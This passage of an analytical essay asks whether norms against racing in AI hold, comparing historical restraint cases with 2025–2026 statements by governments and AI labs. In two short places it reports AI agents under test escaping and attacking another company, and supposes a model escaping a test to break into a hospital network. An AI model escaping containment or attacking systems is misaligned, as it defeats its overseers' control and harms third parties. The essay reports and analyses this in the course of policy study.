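The Allied bomb project began out of fear of a German bomb, but it continued after that fear had passed. In late 1944, American intelligence officers read captured papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else stayed. When Szilard petitioned President Truman in 1945 to consider the moral questions raised by using the bomb, General Leslie Groves and other officers tried to keep the petition from reaching him, according to the Nuclear Museum. The war with Japan was a separate reason to continue, so staying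 on was not necessarily racing. But if a developer says that a rival is forcing its pace, a good test of that claim is whether it slows down once the rival falls behind.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975

According to Time's *Doomsday*, scientists did not attempt such self-policing again until 1974. Biologists had learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some worried that they might accidentally create dangerous bacteria. In July 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers everywhere to suspend certain experiments, such as putting genes from animal tumour viruses into bacteria. Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

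In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre that the 2017 AI principles were named after. They agreed on stricter precautions for riskier experiments, and most of the suspended work could resume. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued its own guidelines the next year.

In February 1975, a count of breaches would have been zero, correctly suggesting that researchers would respect the rules. The record of responses would have been almost empty because there had been no breach to respond to. The best-known breach came in 1977, when researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They said that they had misunderstood the rules and destroyed the material, and a Senate subcommittee questioned them about it. One would expect this kind of excuse and public scrutiny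 under a working norm. The NIH later relaxed many of its rules because the feared dangers had not appeared. Researchers still accepted that they should take precautions in proportion to the risk, so the norm had not eroded.

*Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) takes this history as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves. It is fair evidence, but the moratorium lasted only about seven months and covered only some experiments, so it required little of scientists and was shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense. It also ended before much money was at stake. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, and one of the inventors co-founded Genentech in 1976. Nobody knows whether a moratorium would have held if a dozen such companies had existed.

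### Anti-satellite tests, 2007–2022

Governments test anti-satellite weapons by firing a missile at one of their own satellites. The fragments can stay in orbit for years and hit other spacecraft. The United States destroyed a satellite this way in 1985. No country did so again for more than twenty years, and then four more tests took place. The gap may have been due to a norm or to a lack of interest, so it is a poor baseline.

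| Test | Approximate altitude | Fragments tracked | Public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, January 2007 | 860 km | More than 3,000 | The test was not aimed at any country. |
| United States, February 2008 | 250 km | About 170 | The satellite was falling and carried toxic fuel. |
| India, March 2019 | 280 km | About 130 | The debris would soon fall out of orbit. |
| Russia, November 2021 | 480 km | More than 1,500 | The debris threatened nobody. |

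No government claimed a right to fill orbit with debris, and India and Russia both felt a need to say that their debris was harmless. So governments may have shared an expectation about debris before they shared one about the tests themselves. Other governments protested most about the Chinese and Russian tests, which left the most fragments, but they apparently imposed no serious penalties.

In April 2022, the United States pledged to stop conducting destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile tests. By December, nine other countries had joined it, according to Breaking Defense's *US call for halting kinetic anti-satellite tests gets boost from UN vote* (2022). That month, the UN adopted a resolution calling on every state to do the same. The UN General Assembly's *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022) records 155 votes in favour, 9 against, 9 abstentions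 and 20 members not voting. Vice President Kamala Harris said the vote was "helping establish this as an international norm for space", SpaceNews reported.

The 155 supporters make up 80 per cent of UN members, far more than the one-third that Finnemore and Sikkink associate with a tipping point. But the resolution is not legally binding, as Foye and Rosa Hernández (2022) note in *UN First Committee Calls for ASAT Test Ban*, and only ten governments, about 5 per cent of the membership, had made the pledge themselves. The critical states are the United States, Russia, China and India, which have all carried out anti-satellite tests, according to Gizmodo. China and Russia voted against the resolution and India abstained, as SpacePolicyOnline's *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests* shows. Lithuania's foreign ministry later announced a pledge too, but Lithuania has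 no anti-satellite missiles, so it gave up nothing by making one.

By the end of 2022, there had been two destructive tests in four years, after a gap of eleven years. A count of breaches would have led an observer to expect more tests. The responses suggested there would be fewer, since governments were turning a vague complaint about debris into a specific rule. No further destructive test came to light in the next two years, but that is too short a time to show which measure was the better guide.

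### Heritable genome editing, 2018–2026

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child can pass the change on. In 2015, the organisers of an international summit declared it irresponsible to use the technique on patients at that time. Researchers could still edit embryos in the laboratory, but they were not supposed to use an edited embryo to start a pregnancy.

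In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose DNA he had edited to protect them from HIV. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) said his work "failed to conform with international norms". A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019). Prosecutors showed that his team had forged an ethics certificate, and he pleaded guilty. By then, a third edited baby had been born. China also changed its law, according to Foong's *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2025). The Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* surveyed 106 countries in 2020 and found that 75 prohibited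 heritable genome editing and none permitted it.

At the end of 2019, both measures therefore suggested that the norm would hold. There had been one known offender, and the response to him was about as strong as in any of the nine cases. No other births of gene-edited children have come to light since.

But in 2025, companies took up the idea. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes three American start-ups: Manhattan Genomics, Bootstrap Bio and Preventive. The first two soon closed because of money trouble and internal conflict, according to a WIRED article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, then started Origin Genomics, which tests editing tools on stem cells from donated embryos.

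Tie hopes the data will persuade Congress to lift its ban on trials, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). None of this work breaches the norm, because nobody has started a pregnancy.

Some challengers accept the norm's terms. Tie says safety must come first, but that it would be unethical not to pursue the technique if it proves safe. Others go further. Max Berry, a biotechnology entrepreneur, told a 2025 meeting that this kind of editing is only for enhancement, and that with enough money someone could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. According to Undark, three professional societies expect the necessary safety research to take much more than a decade.

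This challenge was already visible in the original condemnation. The summit that denounced He also rejected a blanket moratorium, as WJCT reported in *Science Summit Denounces Gene-Edited Babies Claim, But Rejects Moratorium*, and its organisers called for a "responsible translational pathway" towards trials. Their position was "not yet". An observer who recorded only how strongly people objected would have missed this, so the form should also note whether objectors regard the rule as permanent. Pacing in AI is also a "not yet" norm, and developers could fully accept it while arguing that the time to go faster has come.

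The new companies have met resistance. In May 2025, the three societies called for a ten-year moratorium (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). In November, they asked regulators, funders and journals to "deny legitimacy and recognition" to anyone working outside the established rules (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025). The Broad Institute licenses two of the newer editing methods and forbids its licensees to use them for heritable changes, which may hinder a company more than any statement.

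Restraint has also required fairly little sacrifice so far. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease can screen their embryos instead of editing them. Undark cites an estimate that couples almost certain to pass one on account for fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. If companies could sell taller or cleverer children, the market would be far larger, and the temptation to edit embryos would be much stronger.

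### The nine cases together

The table gives one forecast date for each case.

| Case and forecast date | Forecast from breaches | Forecast from responses | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval limits, 1934 | Holds | Weakens | Weakened |
| Biological weapons, 1985 | Holds | Holds | Held, despite massive secret cheating |
| Nuclear testing, 1998 | Weakens | Holds | Held |
| Chemical weapons, 2014 | Weakens | Holds | Mixed: Syria continued, but others still condemned it |
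| Mine ban, 2026 | Holds | Weakens | Too early to say |
| Fission secrecy, April 1939 | Fails | Fails | Physicists adopted it in 1940 |
| Recombinant DNA, 1975 | Holds | No forecast | Held |
| Anti-satellite tests, 2022 | Weakens | Strengthens | Too early to say |
| Genome editing, 2019 | Holds | Holds | Held, but under open challenge since 2025 |

Six cases have a reasonably clear outcome. Responses gave the right forecast in four of them and breaches in three. The two measures performed differently in only three cases. Responses did better on naval limits and nuclear testing, and breaches did better on recombinant DNA. If the measures were equally good, responses would still do better in at least two of three such cases half the time.

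The score depends as much on the choice of dates as on the measures. If the nuclear testing forecast dated from 1962, when both measures were wrong, the score would be three each. If the fission forecast dated from June 1940, responses would lead five to three. Neither measure's success on biological weapons should count for much, since both were right only because outsiders didn't know about the Soviet programme.

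Hindsight probably influenced the entries too. In a fairer test, people who don't know the outcome would see only the records up to the forecast date, with the names disguised.

The biggest problem is that these norms are famous partly because most of them survived. Including the norm against bombing civilians would have made responses look like a much worse measure. In 1938, the League of Nations Assembly condemned such bombing, and in September 1939 President Roosevelt appealed to the warring governments to refrain from it. Britain, France and Germany all said they would refrain if their enemies did. Within a few years, both sides were destroying whole cities, so an observer in 1939 who trusted the responses would have been badly wrong about whether the norm would hold.

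The measures' mistakes are more informative than their overall score. Breach counts missed the embryo-editing companies, as they had missed Japan's exit from the naval treaties, because the companies obeyed the rules while trying to change them. Neither measure allowed for a sudden change in the stakes, such as the fall of France, so an observer needs to track separately how tempting it is to break a norm.

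### Which features AI shares with these cases

Four features affect how easily people can follow a norm and how well outsiders can judge it. The last row describes the norm against cutting safety work to get ahead of a rival.

| Case | Large commercial prize | Few leading actors | Outsiders can see a breach | Clear line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval limits | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Biological weapons | No | Yes | Rarely | Partly |
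| Nuclear testing | No | Yes | Usually | Mostly |
| Chemical weapons | No | Yes | Usually | Mostly |
| Mine ban | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Fission secrecy | Possibly, later | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Recombinant DNA | Only later | No | Partly | Mostly |
| Anti-satellite tests | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Genome editing | Possibly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| AI corner-cutting | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Only with a published plan |

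The most obvious difference is what competitors stand to gain. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* compares AI with Asilomar and argues that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. It gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Embryo editing is a partial counterexample, because the companies have so far not started a pregnancy. But they face legal bans in many countries, and they lose much less by waiting than an AI developer would if its rival were about to launch.

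AI has few leading developers, just as fission research had few leading laboratories. This makes an agreement easier to negotiate but each refusal more damaging. Szilard won over physicists in two countries, but the refusal of one group in Paris defeated his plan.

AI most resembles the Soviet biological programme in how hard it is to observe. Radar operators can detect a shattered satellite, but a company can shorten a safety test without outsiders noticing. Both records are therefore likely to be incomplete for AI.

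It is also less clear in AI which acts are forbidden. There is a definite answer to whether a satellite has been destroyed or an embryo placed in a womb. But the Berkeley physicists published a step towards plutonium without knowing that they had crossed a line, and an AI developer with no published testing plan could make the same kind of mistake. Published testing plans would make the AI norm more like the rule against anti-satellite tests, which is narrow enough for outsiders to check.

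None of the nine cases combines large, immediate commercial rewards with breaches that outsiders rarely see. Their record is therefore a weak guide to how well either measure would work for AI, and evidence from AI itself has to count for more.

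## What governments have said and done about the AI race

In most of the historical cases, an observer could start from a breach, such as a nuclear explosion or a sarin attack. Governments have committed few such breaches in AI. The norms against corner-cutting and acceleration apply to developers, and the founding texts don't show that governments ever accepted the military norm. So a government that praises the race usually hasn't broken a rule it had accepted. But it has taken a position on whether anyone should follow such a rule, and an observer can still use the form for recording breaches to note the government's reasons, who objected, and what consequences the objection had.

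A government can refuse international supervision without rejecting restraint. The observer should therefore record whether a government disputes who may impose restraint, how restraint applies, or whether developers should hold back at all.

### The turn from safety to opportunity in 2025

In February 2025, France hosted the AI Action Summit, the successor to the Bletchley and Seoul meetings. China, India and dozens of other countries signed its closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused. The statement was mainly about making AI inclusive and sustainable, and no country had a duty to sign it, so their refusal wasn't a breach.

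The two governments gave very different reasons for not signing the statement. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) recounts that the American vice president, JD Vance, criticised "hand-wringing about safety" and warned that restrictions could paralyse a promising technology. The British government complained that the statement was unclear about global governance and didn't do enough about national security. Britain was disputing how to govern AI, which is application contestation. Vance came closer to validity contestation, because he questioned whether worries about safety should hold developers back, although he also said he wanted international rules that would help the technology grow. A list of countries that didn't sign would hide this difference. Neither country appears to have faced any penalty for refusing.

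That June, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, issued a statement on AI and prosperity that, Kraus found, never used the word "safety". In its 2023 code of conduct, the G7 had asked developers to test for biological threats and for models that could copy themselves. In the June statement, the leaders mostly ignored the possibility that AI could malfunction or that people could misuse it, and worried instead about power grids and about who might miss out on the benefits. The word count is therefore a fair guide here, although the method is crude, since leaders can discuss danger without using the word "safety".

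Leaving out a subject is still weaker evidence than rejecting it. The G7 leaders did not withdraw their code or argue that developers could ignore it, so their statement is stronger evidence of reduced attention than of a change in principle.

The American government was more explicit in July, when it published its AI Action Plan under the title "Winning the Race". The plan said that "AI is far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", and that too many international efforts had promoted burdensome regulation. It also addressed some of AI's risks. A government can want to win a race and still want its companies to finish their tests, so the plan challenged pacing much more directly than the norm against corner-cutting. The words "at this early stage" leave room for stricter rules later, though the plan didn't say what would mark the end of that stage.

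NATO's members went further in one respect, by making a general argument for taking more risk because of a rival. In a 2025 summary of their plan for adopting new technology, they wrote of the need to "win the technology adoption race" and accepted that "some acquisition and procedural risks need to be an inherent part of innovation". But their argument concerns how quickly armed forces buy and use technology, and a procedural risk may mean signing a contract too soon rather than skipping a safety test.

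#### Whether one government explains the change

Trump's return to office in January 2025 is the obvious explanation. Kraus thinks it was a major factor, partly because other leaders may have avoided policies that would irritate him. If so, their silence about safety is weak evidence of what they believed. A prime minister might think developers should be careful but prefer to discuss tariffs in her one meeting with Trump.

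But Kraus also shows that the change had begun earlier. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding European rules for general-purpose AI, arguing that self-regulation would let Europeans compete in "the global race of AI". Only 18 months earlier, France had proposed extending the law to such models. In the autumn of 2024, before Trump took office, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AI that could outdo the sharpest human minds at every task. Anyone measuring erosion from 2024 therefore can't assume that governments had renounced racing by then.

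Kraus lists some evidence against his own thesis, including the first AI dialogue between Britain and China and joint testing by several governments' AI institutes. Britain and the United States had both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. He still thinks cooperation on risks is increasingly the exception. That may be right, but he chose his examples to illustrate a trend, so they can't be used to estimate what share of governments' decisions fit it.

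### Summits and organisations that ask nobody to slow down

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. More than eighty countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration, which called for secure and trustworthy AI but relied on voluntary measures and didn't oblige anyone to delay a model. The American signature alone doesn't show a return to the country's 2023 position. A government can refuse a demanding pledge and sign an undemanding one without changing its mind, so it is better to compare what each text required.

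The United Nations has created an expert body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and a forum for governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to the London think tank Chatham House, such efforts can signal that governments are willing to talk, but the UN generally can't override states' political will on technology. The UN also usually decides by consensus, which tends to weaken texts until nobody objects. On 23 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI, the Associated Press reported. Unlike the panel or the dialogue, the Council can impose binding duties, but the United States and China can each veto them. A briefing doesn't commit the Council's members to any action.

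China has meanwhile built its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. It was founded on 29 July 2026, a year after China proposed it, and concentrates on open-source models and developing countries, according to an opinion article in The Brussels Times. That month, Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country" (The Daily Jagran, 2026). He was objecting to unequal access rather than to haste, and countries that shared their models could still race to develop them.

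#### Who supported pacing

The clearest official support for pacing came from Europe. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, endorsed it on 16 September 2026, and eight EU member states backed a call at the UN for control of frontier models. These statements matter because they came from governments, not only from companies that might benefit from a slowdown. But eight countries are only about 4 per cent of the UN's members, and none is home to the leading American or Chinese developers. Most of them would give up little, as Lithuania did when it renounced anti-satellite tests. Their support had no visible effect when Trump and Xi met the following week.

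Some Americans objected too. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency", according to VOA. Local opposition to data centres was much more costly, blocking or delaying some 75 American projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Brussels Times. But many of the objectors were worried about their electricity bills, and would presumably have objected just as much to data centres unrelated to AI. Their protests can slow AI development, but they don't show that a norm against racing is being enforced, or that anyone thinks developers have a duty to slow down.

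#### The G20 in Miami

The United States has also tried to keep AI rules off other agendas. As host of the G20, a group of large economies, it asked members not to govern AI, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The US cut the G20's working groups to four and put AI under innovation. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* describes a programme that emphasises using AI to raise productivity, with less attention to safety guardrails.

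The G20 leaders' meeting has not yet added any evidence. As of 4 December 2026, it was scheduled for 14 and 15 December, according to *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (2026). If the leaders agree on a text that doesn't mention racing, the omission will be hard to interpret because the host chose the agenda. A government objecting to the omission and refusing to sign would be more informative.

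### What Trump and Xi agreed

Chatham House says competition between the United States and China has brought talks on global AI governance to a standstill. The two governments nevertheless discussed AI with each other repeatedly in 2026. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November.

#### The September dialogue

On the day of the Washington talks, Trump wrote that "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI, would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a 'big topic' with Xi* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that the White House then announced a new dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a new channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both governments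 confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear what kind of incident would be serious enough to use the channel. Suppose that an American model escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese hospital's network. The announcement doesn't settle whether the United States would have to call within an hour, within a week, or at all.

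Neither arrangement limits how fast anyone develops AI, but they could make it easier for a norm to form. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). If Chinese officials learned, for example, that American developers normally tested for ten weeks, they would have less reason to assume that their rivals were cutting corners, and they would have a standard for judging a four-week test.

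The American government was careful to limit what the talks might lead to. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and rejected what he called a "globalist scheme of control". He was disputing who may make the rules. His statement is not, on its own, evidence that he thinks it is acceptable for developers to be careless.

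#### The unwritten agreement in November

After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent told the television channel CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human control of military decisions. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, VOA reported. The two sides' descriptions of what they had agreed differed on this and on a smaller matter from September:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
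|---|---|---|
| The name "super intelligence" | Both countries agreed to use it. | China respects the wording that the American side uses. |
| Incident channel | Both countries agreed to establish one. | The same. |
| Human control | Humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and AI should not be autonomous for major military actions. | The two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. |

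Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي* reports a spokesperson's statement of the Chinese position on the name, and Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua on China's position on human control. The White House reported an agreement on the name, while China reported only that it respected the other side's choice. The name hardly matters in itself, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on the American account of the military agreement alone. Xi may well have agreed to everything that Bessent described. If he didn't, one would expect the Chinese wording to be what it is, a general remark about human control with no military promise.

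In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written summary of their meeting. Bessent's version would cover far more decisions, but it has no text, and there is less evidence that China accepted it.

The lack of a text matters more because the agreement is vague about what it forbids. For example, an officer who approves a hundred targets in an hour because a machine recommended them is involved in the decisions, at least in the narrow sense that he gave the approval. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits commanders could come to rely on such recommendations under the pressure of war.

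The agreement would also restrain racing only indirectly. Bessent said that human control of military operations had "nothing to do with competition", and that in the race itself "We must stay ahead" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Either country could build much more powerful military AI without breaking the agreement, as long as a human gave the orders. In September, the American government had announced a new command for autonomous warfare, which also fits Bessent's account. The agreement might still matter in a crisis, because waiting for a human takes time and Liao says that China's armed forces hope AI will let them act faster than their adversaries.

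In Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" but also said that people had to be careful with AI. Afterwards he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". These positions are consistent if he accepts safety rules that the two governments choose for themselves and rejects rules from an international body. His exception for rules that destroy value is a larger problem, because slowing a leading company for six months could easily cause a large fall in the value of its shares and its suppliers' shares. If every government used this exception, a norm of pacing would forbid very little. An observer should therefore record the exception as a challenge to the norm's validity, even though Trump endorsed safety rules in the same answer.

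The best evidence of a shared norm would be a later complaint that a country had broken it, though a written text would also help. If China accused the United States of letting a machine choose targets, and American officials answered that a human had approved each target, both governments would be treating human control as a duty. If the American officials answered instead that there had never been an agreement, the Shenzhen conversation would look much less important.

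### Chip controls as conduct

Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Trump administration announced restrictions meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips in data centres abroad. Direct sales of such chips to China were already restricted, and the new measures were intended to close a potential loophole, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. The meeting still went ahead, and the Chinese summary of the talks called for cooperation on AI safety but did not mention chips.

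Export controls on chips don't breach the norm against acceleration or the norm against cutting corners, because they slow a rival down without speeding up a country's own development or cutting its safety work. They are more relevant to the military norm, since one of their stated aims is to keep the technology from strengthening China's armed forces. Preventing a rival from gaining an advantage isn't the same as seeking a decisive one, though the two are hard for the Chinese government to tell apart.

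The US government has not been uniformly strict either. It has allowed some sales to China under licence, including Nvidia's H200 chips. Counting only new restrictions or only licences would make US policy look much stricter or much looser than it is.

Whether the controls make racing more likely depends on what the leader does with its lead. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a developer that is far ahead can take more precautions and still stay ahead. A government could use chip controls to slow its rival for six months and give its own developers the extra time for testing. Bessent gave a different purpose, saying that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories "to continue at the frontier". If those laboratories use all of the extra lead to go faster, the controls will not have made development safer.

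The controls may also make an agreement harder to reach. In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, each country holds back only if it expects the other to. Chinese officials who believe that the United States wants to keep them permanently behind have less reason to expect American restraint, whatever Trump says at a summit. American officials could answer that they can't rely on Chinese promises without verification, so they have to restrict what China can do. Both concerns are reasonable, but the controls partly address the American concern in a way that worsens the Chinese one.

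Beijing's threat over losing chips is potentially the most costly response by one government to another in this record. Neither government has threatened the other with anything comparable for allowing its companies to shorten their safety tests.

### Arguments against restraint, and replies

Officials who reject pacing have serious arguments, mainly that losing the lead would be dangerous, that whoever took it would be careless, and that stopping now would be unfair.

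#### Losing the lead would be dangerous

Chatham House says each country hopes superintelligence (SI) will bring an advantage its rivals can't match, and regards losing the race as a threat to its existence. Trump said in November that "whoever wins SI wins." On this view, a government that lets a hostile rival overtake it has failed to protect its citizens. Bessent made a more practical argument, saying that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and that the United States needs the best models to defend itself.

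The argument is strongest if the lead is small. Trump says the United States is ahead "by a lot", and if he is right, it should have some time to spare. A country that is nine months ahead could spend ten weeks on a safety test and still be more than six months ahead. But if its rival did no comparable testing, four such delays would use up the whole lead.

The size of the American lead is uncertain. The Brussels Times reports that the American share of use on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, fell from about 70 per cent to about 30 per cent in a year. But most of the Chinese models gaining ground there are cheap and below the frontier, so the figures are better evidence of what customers will pay for than of who has the most capable AI.

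Needing good models for defence is also no reason to test them less. Bessent's claim that such attacks come from Chinese models doesn't fit the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and attacked another American company. A government that cares about its citizens' safety has to worry about losing control of its own country's AI as well as about its rival's AI.

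#### A pause could favour the less careful

If only careful developers slow down, careless ones may get ahead. This is a good objection to pausing alone, but a slower pace also makes the careful developer safer, so whether pausing alone helps depends on which effect is larger.

Suppose a careful leader has an 80 per cent chance of building superintelligence first and a careless rival has a 20 per cent chance. If the leader wins, the risk of disaster is 10 per cent, and if the rival wins, it is 30 per cent. The total risk is then

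0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%

Now suppose that the leader slows down, which halves its own risk to 5 per cent but raises the rival's chance of winning. The total risk falls to 12.5 per cent if that chance rises to 30 per cent, but increases to 15 per cent if the chance reaches 40 per cent. The break-even point is 36 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the example shows that slowing down can help a less careful rival and still reduce the total risk, as long as it doesn't help the rival too much.

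Officials who use this argument also have to know which developer is less careful. Each government tends to assume that the other is. Soviet scientists wrongly made the same assumption about American biological weapons.

The usual reply is that both countries should slow down together. That would answer the objection if each could check what the other was doing, but Chatham House thinks enforceable agreements are not politically viable for either country at present. China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights, the numbers that determine how a model works, and the United States sees no reason to accept international limits when it can regulate its own companies. Until that changes, the objection is strong against any plan that depends on trust. It is weaker against finishing a planned safety test, which usually delays a developer by weeks and can be required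 by a government without another country's permission.

#### Pacing would freeze the American lead

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down. China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as fearmongering, and the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, called it a Cold War playbook, according to The Brussels Times. Beijing had some reason to be suspicious. Amodei had combined the proposed slowdown with tighter export controls to keep the lead of democracies "as large as possible". China has also been adding electricity generation much faster than the United States, so a limit now might stop it just as its advantages began to matter.

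Beijing was answering an American executive, though, and the American government had also rejected pacing. Al Bayan quotes Trump making the opposite accusation to reporters in September, that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead. Each side suspected that the other would use restraint to hold it back. China doesn't reject every safety norm, since it accepts that humans should keep control of AI. It objects to pacing mainly because it considers the terms unfair. Zimmermann and colleagues found that complaints of unfairness, among others, could turn a dispute about a rule into a rejection of it. Japan's naval officers made a similar complaint about the Washington ratios.

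Whether pacing would freeze the gap between leader and laggard depends on its design. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on some measure of capability and the laggard's scores 80. If both agree to improve by at most 10 points a year, the gap will still be 20 points after three years. If they instead agree that nobody may go beyond 110 without passing certain safety tests, the leader would reach the limit first, and the laggard could catch up while the leader worked on the tests. A third option, from Stafford and Trager's model, is for the leader to share older discoveries in return for the laggard's restraint.

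Chinese officials would have less reason to call either of these arrangements unfair, but American officials would have more reason to refuse, because their country would give up part of its lead. Any design will favour one side to some extent, and a government that supports only the version that favours it may just be seeking an advantage. The most convincing sign that either government accepts a duty to hold back would be its support for a version that puts it at a disadvantage.

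## What AI companies have said and done about the AI race

The norms against corner-cutting and acceleration would bind companies rather than governments, so only companies can break them. But since the start of 2025, companies have done few things that an outsider could prove were breaches. They have published safety reports late, weakened promises and made many quick launches, but they have rarely cited a rival as the reason. OpenAI and Anthropic both did, though to explain a change in their written rules rather than a particular launch.

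### Promises with an exception for rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised the policy it uses to decide which safeguards a dangerous model needs. Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), says that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed and that an adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

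The public acknowledgement is valuable because it would let outsiders see when OpenAI used the exception. But the pledge OpenAI signed in Seoul a year earlier made no allowance for careless rivals. Suppose nine developers all keep their safeguards at 8 on a scale of 10, and all have the same exception as OpenAI. If one of them launches a dangerous model with safeguards at 3, the other eight may lower theirs to 4 and still be more protective than the offender. The least careful developer would then strongly influence everyone's standard.

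Anthropic went further in February 2026 by dropping its commitment to pause development if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to keep them safe, as Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts. The company had made the commitment in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. Version 3.0, which removed it, also introduced "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself against. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

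Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that the world is no safer if one company pauses while the others race ahead. Tech Trenches, a software developer's blog, accepts his logic and finds that the most worrying part, because the industry's strongest promise did not last once it became a disadvantage, even without anyone having to lie.

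Kaplan's reason comes close to the definition of racing. A company that would pause with a long lead but not with a short one is saying that it would accept more risk because a rival is close. This was not yet a breach, because Anthropic had not said that its models had advanced beyond what its safeguards could handle. But Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, the Associated Press reported, so a developer will seldom have the lead that would oblige it to stop. Under the earlier test for disguised challenges, the change counts as a dispute over the norm's validity.

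#### Two smaller cases at Anthropic

Anthropic's conduct in 2025 was mixed. That February, its safety team warned Amodei that the soon-to-launch Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He delayed the launch, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less powerful than it had feared. The delay was short, but the norm against corner-cutting requires such delays, and Anthropic accepted this one even though a rival's launch gave it a reason not to.

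In May, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under its third level of safety protections. In 2023 it had promised to define the fourth level before reaching the third, including the capability thresholds and the tests that would warn that a model was nearing them. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the detailed warning tests were missing. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that its current policy contained thresholds for the fourth level. Anthropic had disclosed the change only in a marked-up document linked from its website, so few outsiders could object until a journalist compared the versions.

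### Late and missing safety reports

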